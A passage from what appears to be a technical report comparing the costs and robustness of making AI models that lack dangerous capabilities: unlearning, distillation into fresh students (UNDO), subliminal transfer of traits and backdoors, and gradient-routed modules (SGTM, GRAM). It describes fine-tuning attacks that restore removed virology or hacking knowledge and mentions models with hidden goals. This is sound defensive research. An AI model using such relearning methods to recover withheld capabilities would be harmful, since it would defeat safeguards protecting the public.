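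Searching for good settings can take far more compute than the final run. *The WMDP Benchmark* considered every layer from the third to the last, with five run lengths and five retain weights. On a model with 32 layers, trying every combination would take 750 runs. Many would be very short, but all 750 together would use as much compute as 249 of the longest runs. A sensible team would try far fewer combinations, and could start from the settings that worked on the previous checkpoint.

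Each promising candidate then needs checking. A low score on the forget set isn't enough, because *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, finds that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. The team also has to measure general ability, performance on neighbouring subjects and the quality of longer answers, where faults like the repeated word "work" appear. It has to run the relearning test at several learning rates, because a model that resists relearning at one rate may not at another. These runs use little compute, so most of the cost is engineers' time, and the checks delay the variant's release.

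*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) lists ordinary fine-tuning among the things that can bring back apparently forgotten behaviour, so unlearning should come after all other training. A later update, such as a small fix to the model's tone or tool use, means testing the variant again and perhaps repeating the unlearning. Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one can make the removal last longer, but it adds a much larger training run.

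## Distilling a restricted student model

Distillation replaces a model's weights, while unlearning alone leaves most of them nearly unchanged. The developer first unlearns the capability in a copy of the finished model, then uses that copy as the teacher and trains a student to reproduce its outputs. A student that starts from random weights has to learn every ability from those outputs, so it shouldn't learn one that they no longer show. Most disagreement about this method is over how large the student's training run has to be.

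### Why a fresh student learns only what the teacher shows

In distillation, the student often learns from the teacher's whole list of probabilities for the next token instead of only the token that actually comes next. The list is more informative because it includes the other tokens that would have been reasonable. The usual loss measures the gap between the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} P_t(v)\,\log\frac{P_t(v)}{S_t(v)}$$

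Here $P_t(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, $S_t(v)$ is the student's, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

A teacher that has unlearned virology with MaxEnt gives every possible next token in a virology paper about the same probability. The student can match that by recognising the topic and spreading its own probabilities evenly, which takes no knowledge of viruses, even though the teacher's weights still contain that knowledge.

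In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this on two tasks small enough that they could train the models from scratch. For the language task, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. For the arithmetic task, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on all four operations, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For each task they also trained an "oracle" model that never saw the unwanted material.

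Their first experiment compared models with nearly identical behaviour but different weights. They fine-tuned the model that knew Korean until its outputs nearly matched the oracle's, and trained a randomly initialised model to do the same. They then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The model that had once known Korean recovered it quickly, while the randomly initialised one learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The results on the arithmetic task followed the same pattern. So an unlearning method could make a model behave like one trained on filtered data and still leave it easy to retrain in the removed capability.

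Next, they replaced the oracle with teachers that had unlearned the subject by ordinary methods. MaxEnt raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss of a model that assigns every token equal probability, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Fresh students distilled from such teachers relearned the subject much more slowly than the teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The test was severe because the attacker had about 8 million tokens of Korean, sixteen times as much text as Roland and colleagues allow, and could choose from ten learning rates.

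A student's resistance to relearning depends on how thoroughly its teacher unlearned the restricted capability. In arithmetic, the teacher began with about 87% accuracy both on addition and subtraction and on multiplication and division. MaxEnt reduced these to 80% and 1.3%, while RMU reduced them to 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from the RMU teacher resisted relearning less well. In an informal trial on children's stories, a student distilled from a teacher that had unlearned how to tell stories involving trees was also easy to retrain.

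Hacking would be harder to keep out of a student model than Korean, because the outputs of a teacher that still debugs well reveal a lot about how programs fail, and the student will learn that too.

### Mixing noise into a copy of the weights

Lee and colleagues gave their fresh students as many training updates as the original models had in pretraining. To reduce that, they proposed a method called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer unlearns the capability, makes a damaged copy of the unlearned model, and distils the unlearned model into the copy until the wanted behaviour recovers. This formula sets the damage:

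$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$\theta$ stands for a model's weights and $N$ for random numbers like those used to initialise a new network. The mixing setting $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is a copy of the teacher, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1 it is a new random network. At the setting used for most comparisons, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and then shifts by 0.06 times a random number.

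The damage falls on wanted and unwanted abilities alike, but distillation repairs only what the teacher still shows. Lee and colleagues stopped each run when the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained subject, or after one pass through the pretraining data. They scored the result on this scale:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{R_{\text{UNDO}} - R_{\text{unlearning}}}{R_{\text{filtering}} - R_{\text{unlearning}}}$$

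$R$ is a model's performance on the removed subject after the relearning attack. A score of 0 means UNDO did no better than unlearning alone, and 1 means it matched a model trained on filtered data.

Raising $\alpha$ made the student more robust but lengthened the repair. In the language task, robustness and repair time rose roughly in proportion, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while the arithmetic task needed 0.55 or more. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the student had to train on about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language task and 20% in the arithmetic task. $\beta$ mattered much less.

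Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, while needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Both figures come from the language and arithmetic tasks.

### The weapons-knowledge test

The same team also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, using the WMDP questions on biology and hacking. Google trained the model on 2 trillion tokens. The team had neither that corpus nor the compute to match it, so they distilled on 300 million tokens of web text, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations, 0.015% as much. Each run took about seven hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. With so little text, the student couldn't recover from heavy damage:

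| Noise setting $\alpha$ | General knowledge (MMLU) after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25%, the same as guessing |

They therefore used $\alpha = 0.25$ for the main test. UNDO made the effects of both MaxEnt and RMU harder to reverse in biology and hacking across a range of relearning attacks, but general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%. Given that loss, UNDO balanced robustness and general ability about as well as competing methods, whereas it had been clearly better on the language and arithmetic tasks.

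Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation data, and expect a company with its own corpus to do better. This is plausible, but testing it would take a lot of compute. If Gemma-2-2B needed the same 20% to 35% of its corpus as the small models did at $\alpha = 0.6$, the student would have to train on 400 to 700 billion tokens, at least 1,300 times as many as it did.

WMDP's dangerous and harmless texts also differ in style, and the team suspected that unlearning was picking up on that difference. They therefore had a Gemini model convert both collections into questions and answers in a common format. This conversion takes little compute compared with the training run, but it adds engineering time for each restricted subject.

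### What the saving amounts to

Labelling only 0.01% of the data saves little money, since filtering a whole frontier corpus would cost only about $170,000 by the earlier estimate. The 0.01% may be too low, because the MaxEnt settings for the language task allow up to about 820,000 tokens of Korean, or 0.04% of the corpus. The practical advantage is that the developer doesn't have to find every dangerous document. The student can train on the whole corpus, including the dangerous text, because it learns almost nothing from the teacher's outputs on that text.

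The compute figure counts the student's training steps but leaves out the teacher, which processes every token the student trains on. Processing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so when the teacher and student are the same size, distillation uses about a third more compute per token than ordinary pretraining. This applies to the arithmetic task, where the team used the same batch size for both kinds of training. In the language task, they used smaller batches for distillation, which saved more compute than the teacher used.

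The table applies these ratios to the illustrative $400 million pretraining run, assuming that every step processes the same amount of text. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| Method | Share of a full run's steps | Student's training | With the teacher's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on filtered data | 100% | 400 | no teacher |
| Fresh student, full length | 100% | 400 | 533 |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80% | 240–320 | 320–427 |
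| UNDO, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 20–35% | 80–140 | 107–187 |

The student's weights are new, so the developer probably has to post-train it from the start. A variant made with UNDO at its strongest setting would cost $470 million to $577 million, including $100 million for post-training and $50 million for data, testing and serving, compared with $550 million for filtered pretraining. The weaker setting would cost $257 million to $337 million but make the student less resistant to relearning.

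Distillation might be much faster than this in practice. A teacher's probabilities contain more information per token than raw text does, and Lee and colleagues expect that companies have better techniques than theirs. Oddly, their fresh students needed about as many steps as pretraining, possibly because the original models were undertrained and so pretraining was short. If a company could distil a fresh student in a tenth of the steps, the run would cost about $53 million, including the teacher.

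But faster distillation would also weaken the case for UNDO, because a developer would gain less by keeping some of the old weights. At around half the cost of retraining, UNDO already saves little compared with ordinary distillation from an unlearned teacher, and its student is less robust than a fresh one. There is also a risk that the damaged copy of a very expensive model never fully recovers.

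UNDO may be more useful as a trial run before a full distillation. A developer could run it for a tenth of the cost of retraining, then attack the result to check whether the unlearning was thorough enough. With filtered pretraining, the developer learns how well the filter worked on the full-size model only after paying for the run.

There is also a more general argument that robust removal must take a lot of compute. The weights that support a neural network's knowledge of virology also support chemistry, reading comprehension and much else, so removing the capability thoroughly means rebuilding whatever else those weights were doing. On this view, robust removal requires serious damage to the network, though that may not be sufficient, and the compute needed will always be closer to that of retraining than to that of fine-tuning. The oracle experiment supports this, as do past cases in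 which a short fine-tuning run reversed unlearning.

However, this argument generalises from the methods researchers have tried, and it probably doesn't apply equally to every capability. If a few weights hold most of a model's specialist facts, a developer could add noise to those weights alone and repair the damage with far less compute. This seems more likely to work for individual facts than for broad skills such as hacking. Nobody has yet shown a large model that lost a capability this way and withstood a strong relearning attack.

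### What else can pass from teacher to student

A student can pick up traits that its training text never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe its discovery by Cloud and colleagues, who trained a student on number sequences generated by a teacher biased towards a particular animal and found that the student came to favour the same animal. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights, and their theory tied the effect to shared starting weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a small experiment with the same result. A student reached 75.16% accuracy on the teacher's hidden task when the two shared starting weights and 9.52% when they didn't, about the same as a student with no distillation.

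Tang and colleagues found that transfer doesn't require shared weights, so distilling into a fresh student may not prevent it. They worked mostly with models of 160 million parameters. When students learned from number sequences, 97% of those built on the teacher's base model ended up favouring the animal more than any control student did, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the student's base model had different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, and the typical gain was under one point. When students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities, as they do in UNDO, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

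These experiments concern harmless preferences in small models, so they are weak evidence on whether a student could absorb hacking skill. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour) transferred in a similar way, but the capability was only predicting the outputs of a small random network.

One way a student can learn filtered content is through the probabilities its teacher gives to words that aren't in the text. Tang and colleagues removed every mention of the animal from the training text, but the teacher still gave its name some probability at many points, and the student learned from that. Transfer fell sharply when they excluded animal names from the loss. A developer that distilled from an unrestricted teacher on filtered text would face the same problem. Suppose the filter removes every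 passage that names the reagent for a dangerous step but keeps a harmless one that names a different reagent for a similar step. The teacher gives both reagents a high probability when it reads the harmless passage, so the student learns both. The developer therefore has to clean the teacher as well as the text.

To save storage or compute, developers sometimes keep only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, which could make this worse. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the transfer was strongest when the student saw only the top 5 to 30 tokens.

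A partly noised copy is a harder case because it doesn't start fresh. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, as in the weapons-knowledge test, the student is the teacher with every weight multiplied by 0.75. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets the original theorem as applying to models close to a shared starting point, where a student's first update moves partly in the direction the teacher's weights have moved. The paper adds that later updates can move in other directions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that the teacher and student need similar internal structures.

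A lightly noised copy keeps many of the teacher's structures, so training it to imitate the teacher's outputs might rebuild some of the hidden capability along with the visible ones. This could explain why UNDO is less robust at low noise, but the reason could also be simpler: light noise leaves the capability partly intact. No published experiment has tried to distinguish between these explanations.

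The relearning test would reveal a capability that came back either way, but it would miss a preference or backdoor that nobody thought to look for. A company worried that its unrestricted model has hidden goals therefore has a reason to pay to train a fresh student. It should still test that student, because Tang and colleagues saw traits pass between unrelated models.

### When the company was going to distil anyway

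These costs apply in full only if the company trains the student solely to get a restricted variant. Many companies already distil smaller models because they are faster and cheaper to serve. Such a company can unlearn the dangerous capability in a copy of the teacher first, then distil the student from that copy. At the earlier estimate of about $670,000 for twenty unlearning runs, the extra compute cost is trivial, and the marginal cost is little more than the cost of testing.

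Distillation is common enough to make this realistic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that frontier laboratories "routinely distill their own models" to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says more cautiously that developers may distil their flagships "in select cases". Both documents are mainly about competitors copying models without permission, so neither gives the number of products made by distillation.

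Google is the clearest example. Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a podcast interview with the company's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, calls distillation "the engine behind every Flash model breakthrough". Flash is Google's line of small, fast models. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that Google released Flash models at a record pace while repeatedly delaying its flagship Pro model. It isn't public whether each release involved a new distillation run or only further post-training.

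No developer publishes what its own distilled line costs, but the cost can be roughly estimated. If the student has a tenth of the teacher's parameters and the teacher cost $400 million to pretrain, training the student on the whole corpus costs about $40 million. Running the teacher over the corpus costs another $133 million, which is most of the total. With a tenth of the corpus, the two together cost about $17 million. A company that wanted both an unrestricted small model and a restricted one would have to distil twice, at a similar cost each time, because the two students need different teachers.

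Some distillation uses much less text because the student is already pretrained and only needs to learn particular skills. The best public figures come from Anthropic, which says three Chinese companies ran distillation campaigns against its Claude models and collected over 16 million exchanges targeting reasoning, coding and tool use. If the average exchange held 10,000 tokens, that would be about 160 billion tokens, or about 1% of a 16.5-trillion-token corpus. LawAI reports that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models.

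Distillation of this kind could reduce the cost of repeating post-training, which is most of the total cost of some restricted variants. A developer could pretrain a base model on filtered data, then train it on the unrestricted model's solutions to coding and mathematics problems instead of repeating all of the reinforcement learning. No published work has measured how much of the skill gained from reinforcement learning would transfer to the student, or how much hacking skill would transfer with it.

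But a clean teacher doesn't help if the student was pretrained on unfiltered text, because the student's weights already contain the dangerous knowledge. For the removal to last, the student has to start from random weights or a filtered base model. A company that makes its small models by pruning a large one, or by further training an older one, would have to change its process, and the cost of that change is part of the cost of the restricted variant.

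The variant would also be less capable than the flagship. The Frontier Model Forum describes the loss from distillation as "minimal" but gives no measurements. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication that covered the same interview with Dean, reports that each generation of Flash matches the previous generation's Pro, which would put an alignment team about one generation behind. The student also inherits whatever its teacher lost in unlearning, which can include some computer science, so a research team might prefer the ordinary small model, guarded more closely.

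## One training run with removable modules

Unlearning and distillation both begin with a finished model whose weights already mix dangerous knowledge with everything else. Modular pretraining tries to prevent this mixing by storing knowledge of each dangerous subject in its own part of the network. Developers can delete a part to make a restricted variant and keep the full network as the unrestricted model, so one pretraining run could supply both.

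### Steering what a network learns

Training repeats two passes. In the forward pass, the network predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the prediction error to compute each weight's gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Gradient routing alters only the backward pass. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradients by factors that depend on the text:

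$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

Here $L(z)$ is the error on a piece of text $z$, $v$ is any value the network computes along the way, and the $u$ are the values it computes directly from $v$. Ordinary training sets every $\alpha$ to 1. Setting some to 0 blocks learning along those paths for that text. The network can then use all of its weights to predict a virology paper, while only a few chosen neurons learn from it.

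Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories. They added spare neurons, routed to them what the model learned from stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland (20% of the stories), and deleted them after training. A few steps of ordinary fine-tuning then repaired the damage from the deletion. When every tree story was labelled, training a new model with those stories filtered out was still the most robust way to remove the subject. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, because the filtered model learned about trees from the unlabelled stories. In the routed model, the spare neurons had already specialised in trees, so they took in much of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

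However, routing made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed. In a larger test, on a 700-million-parameter model, the team routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons hurt the model's predictions of ordinary web text slightly more than its predictions of weapons-related biology papers. The damage was greater on biology only after 32 steps of repair training on web text and some retraining on two of the biology papers. Loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The results also depended heavily on which text the team routed, where they sent it and how strongly they blocked the rest, so a developer would have to find those settings by experiment.

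### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM reserves a small share of each layer for the restricted subject. In the paper's largest model, that share was one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the MLP, the feed-forward block that processes each token separately. The training program treats each text according to its label.

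| Label on the text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Clearly something else | All except the reserved weights | General weights only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

The 2024 method blocked gradients partway through the backward pass, which also disturbed the gradients of other weights. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then sets the general weights' gradients to zero before the update.

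The main test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The comparison models were trained with either a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, or a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the results as compute ratios, converted from the paper's "compute penalties" (a 5% penalty is a ratio of 0.95).

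| Method | Biology (to remove) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (to keep) | General knowledge (to keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept much more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. The filtered models scored above 1 on general knowledge because they trained on more general text with the compute that filtering freed. SGTM still trains on the biology articles, so it can't do that, and it also learns general knowledge a little less efficiently. Compensating for a ratio of 0.95 on the illustrative $400 million pretraining run would cost about $21 million.

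The model treated with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, returned to the unfiltered model's level on biology after fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text. For the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model, an attacker had to supply 92 million tokens each, about two-thirds as much biology text as the whole corpus contained (about 137 million tokens).

Shilov and colleagues designed SGTM mainly to produce a restricted model. When they first tried to get both models from one run, the unrestricted model, tested before the reserved weights were deleted, scored only 0.15 on biology. The general weights had learned nothing from articles labelled as biology, and there were too few reserved weights to hold the subject alone. The team then let biology text update some of the shared weights and reserved four times as many hidden units. These changes raised the unrestricted model's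 biology score to 0.70 and left its general knowledge at about the level of an ordinary model's. They also raised the restricted model's biology score from 0.01 to 0.12, compared with 0.05 for the weak filter. Stricter isolation of a subject therefore makes the restricted model safer but the unrestricted model worse at that subject.

### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues, at the research company AE Studio working with Anthropic, built on both methods. Their version, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), keeps the ordinary network at full size and adds extra parts for the restricted subjects. Each layer has one large core MLP and one small MLP, or module, for each subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

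$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core MLP, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each switch $m_i$ is 0 or 1, and $m_1$ is always 1. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core MLP had 6,400 hidden units per layer and each module had 640. Each module had 49.2 million weights across the whole network, about 6% of the model.

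During training, the subject of each batch of text decides which parts work and which parts learn.

- On general text, the core MLP and all the other shared weights make the prediction and learn from it. In the 800-million-parameter run, the program also switched on one randomly chosen module for a fifth of these batches and let it learn too, so that general ability wouldn't depend on which modules were on.
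- On virology text, the shared weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch. The shared weights learned from it only half the time in that run. The other modules stay off.

Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the shared weights as frozen while the model trains on dual-use text. That is the strictest setting. Roland and colleagues chose a looser one, and their sweep on children's stories shows why. All the figures are compute ratios.

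| Share of special-subject batches that also update the shared weights | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

If the shared weights learn from none of the batches on the restricted subject, the removal is effective but the model is weaker at everything. Letting them learn from all of these batches produces a very good model, but the removal is nearly useless because a short fine-tuning run restores the subject. Roland and colleagues recommend letting the shared weights learn from 30% to 50% of the batches.

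How often the modules are active on general text during training also has to be chosen carefully. If they are never active, the model scores 0.98 on general text with every module off but only 0.87 with one on. If one is always active, the core comes to depend on the modules, and the model scores only 0.79 with all of them off.

After training, the developer picks a capability profile by setting the switches. With the modules ordered as virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, the settings $m = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1)$ give a variant that lacks virology and cybersecurity. If the model will run as an agent inside the company, deleting the two modules from the copy its servers load is better than switching them off, because software could switch them back on. Switches can also take values between 0 and 1. Scaling a module's output from 0 up to 1 steadily raised the score on its subject and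 left general text unaffected, so a developer could offer partial access.

### Reading a compute ratio

To calculate a compute ratio, Roland and colleagues evaluate the baseline model on each subject about 100 times during its training and fit this curve to the results:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

$L(s)$ is the baseline's loss after $s$ training steps, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers. Running the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the baseline had any particular loss $\ell$:

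$$L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0 \qquad\qquad \text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{variant}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1, $s_0$ is 0, and the final loss on some subject is 2.00 for the baseline and 2.10 for the variant. Then $A$ cancels, and the ratio is $(2.00/2.10)^{10}$, or about 0.61. The variant predicts that subject as well as the baseline did 61% of the way through its training. A 5% higher loss is equivalent to losing nearly two-fifths of the run because each small improvement late in training takes a lot of compute. A variant scores above 1 if its final loss is lower than the baseline's.

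A score of 0.5 means half the training, which doesn't imply half the ability to plan an attack. If the baseline is a very capable model, it may have been dangerous well before the halfway point of its training.

### Children's stories

The first GRAM experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each got a module, and stories on the other 44 formed the general corpus. The models had 26 million parameters. To compare methods, Roland and colleagues used each one to produce five capability profiles, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one. They also tested DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own expert of equal size and has no shared core MLP.

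| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Branching with full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

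The filtered models scored 0.78 even on topics they had never trained on, because a story about a deadline uses mostly the same words and plots as any other children's story. The filtered models are therefore the right comparison, and GRAM came within about 0.02 of them in every column. Both branched methods appear to have removed more, partly because they were also weaker on general stories. MaxEnt seemed to remove the topics reasonably well, but the relearning test brought them back almost to the baseline. DEMix failed because each expert had to learn basic English again from its own small share of the text.

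GRAM also worked with more modules. When the same total amount of special text was divided among 20 topics instead of four, its scores on general stories and kept topics stayed close to 0.9. The removed topics became slightly easier to predict, probably because each module had less text to learn from. A developer that wants a single restricted variant doesn't need 20 modules, but it might want separate modules for hacking and pathogens so that it can restore one without the other.

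### Four dual-use subjects

The second experiment trained models of 800 million parameters on realistic text. The general corpus held about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The four special subjects were virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and code in Lisp, a language rare enough to stand in for a company's private codebase. Each had about 40 million tokens. The team processed some ordinary scientific papers in the general corpus the same way as the special ones, so that a low score on virology would reflect missing virology data rather than unfamiliar formatting.

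GRAM and adapters both scored close to filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. With its module fully on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology, and the adapter method scored about 0.95. Roland and colleagues report that both methods did slightly better than filtering on the kept subjects. They suggest that GRAM did so because it trains on all four special subjects, and what it learns from one may help with another.

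The methods differ more in the resources they require. The table shows totals for all five profiles, relative to a baseline of 1. The stored-weight figures for adapters and GRAM are based on four modules, each about 6% of the model's size.

| Method | Training compute | Weights to store | Removed subjects after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining | 5 | 5 | Still largely missing |
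| Branching with full copies | 1 | 5 | Still largely missing |
| Branching with adapters | 1 | about 1.25 | Still largely missing |
| GRAM | 1 | about 1.25 | Still largely missing |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 1 | 5 | Close to the baseline again |

Roland and colleagues shortened the GRAM and adapter runs slightly so that their total compute would match the baseline's. A GRAM module was active on a little over a fifth of the batches and increased the weights in use by about 6%, so it added between 1% and 2% to the compute.

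When the team switched on all four modules at once, GRAM's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, even though the model had never been trained that way. Adapters, by contrast, interfere with one another when several are active. This difference matters a lot to a company that sells many combinations of abilities, but hardly at all to one that wants a single restricted research model.

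### When half the labels are missing

In the other test, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text and used 400-million-parameter models. The filtered model and the adapter method had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so their shared weights learned from whatever virology or cybersecurity papers it contained. GRAM ran every module on the unlabelled batches and updated all the weights.

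| Method, with half the text unlabelled | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Branching with adapters | – | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Filtering is normally the standard for judging removal, and here GRAM clearly beat it. Absorption is the likely explanation, though Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed it. Shilov and colleagues measured the same effect in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. The model's general weights learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

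No frontier-sized corpus will have perfect labels, so this is the best technical argument for modules over filtering. However, both experiments removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes its mistakes on the hard cases. It would correctly label a paper called "Transmission of avian influenza in ferrets" but miss a veterinary blog post that explains the same method in everyday words. If the module has learned to recognise virology from formal papers, it may not absorb the blog post. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

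Absorption could also make filtering cheaper, because a developer could label only the text it was sure about and leave the rest to the module. The savings would be small, since a careful filter costs little compared with a frontier training run. The larger benefit would be keeping chemistry and programming text that a strict filter would wrongly remove, because the developer wouldn't have to discard doubtful documents.

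### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, with the training text growing from about 1 billion tokens to about 100 billion. At every size, GRAM and adapters performed similarly to a filtered model that kept only virology. The performance gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject, while a growing share of what larger models learn is specific to one subject and is lost when that subject's module is removed.

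The trend is encouraging, but the ratios compare each variant with a baseline of its own size, and the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Resistance to relearning improved partly because the attack stayed at half a million tokens per subject while the training text grew a hundredfold. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology jumped above the trend for a reason unrelated to size.

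The jump came from a detail of the training code. A large run can't process a whole batch at once, so the program splits the batch into pieces, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights. With GRAM, the pieces may belong to different subjects, and the program has to keep gradients from text that a module shouldn't learn from out of that module's total. The team fully separated the gradients only at 5 billion parameters. When they tested both methods of adding up gradients on a 200-million-parameter model, GRAM's score on kept subjects was 0.75 with the simpler method and 1.11 with the better one, while the score for adapters moved only from 0.83 to 0.90. In the smaller runs, the team had compensated by showing GRAM the special text three or four times as often as its natural share, which they now think was unnecessary. They needed a careful comparison to notice the problem in a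 model that is tiny by current standards. In a frontier run, the same mistake could make the unrestricted model lose a quarter of its training on a subject that customers pay for.

### What the saving is for two models

GRAM's headline fivefold cut in training compute is correct for five profiles. Filtering needs one training run per profile and GRAM needs only one in total, so the saving depends on the number of profiles. A developer that wants an unrestricted model and one restricted variant would otherwise train two models, so GRAM can save at most half the training compute.

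As with branching, the saving shrinks if each profile needs its own post-training. In that case, $N$ profiles made from one pretraining run use

$$(1 - s) + N s = 1 + (N - 1)\,s$$

times the compute of a single complete training run, where $s$ is again the post-training share. Separate filtered models use $N$ times as much as one run. The table divides the second figure by the first.

| Post-training as a share of the training bill | Saving factor, two profiles | Saving factor, five profiles |
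|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

GRAM's cost is even closer to that of branching, which also needs only one full pretraining run. By the earlier estimate, branching's extra stage on the withheld text costs $8 million to $44 million on a $400 million run. GRAM's 1% to 2% of extra arithmetic costs $4 million to $8 million. Making up any loss of general ability would add to this, by about $17 million at the 0.96 ratio from the test with missing labels. A developer would choose GRAM for reasons other than compute cost, such as its tolerance of missing labels or because the unrestricted model learns the dual-use subjects throughout pretraining instead of in a late stage.

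Unlike either modular method, a separate filtered run leaves the unrestricted model's training alone. With modules, a fault in the routing code or one wrong setting harms both models, including the company's most valuable one, and the developer may find out only after paying for the run. A careful developer would therefore run trials at several smaller sizes first, and the cost estimate should include them.

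### Why nobody should budget for it yet

Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text. Prediction error is a good guide to general ability, but none of the experiments asked a model to find a flaw in a program or plan a laboratory procedure. The cybersecurity data consisted of research papers on security, networking and operating systems. Removing what a model learned from those papers would leave most of its ability to break into a computer, because that ability comes mostly from code, and the general corpus contained about 2.4 billion tokens of code.

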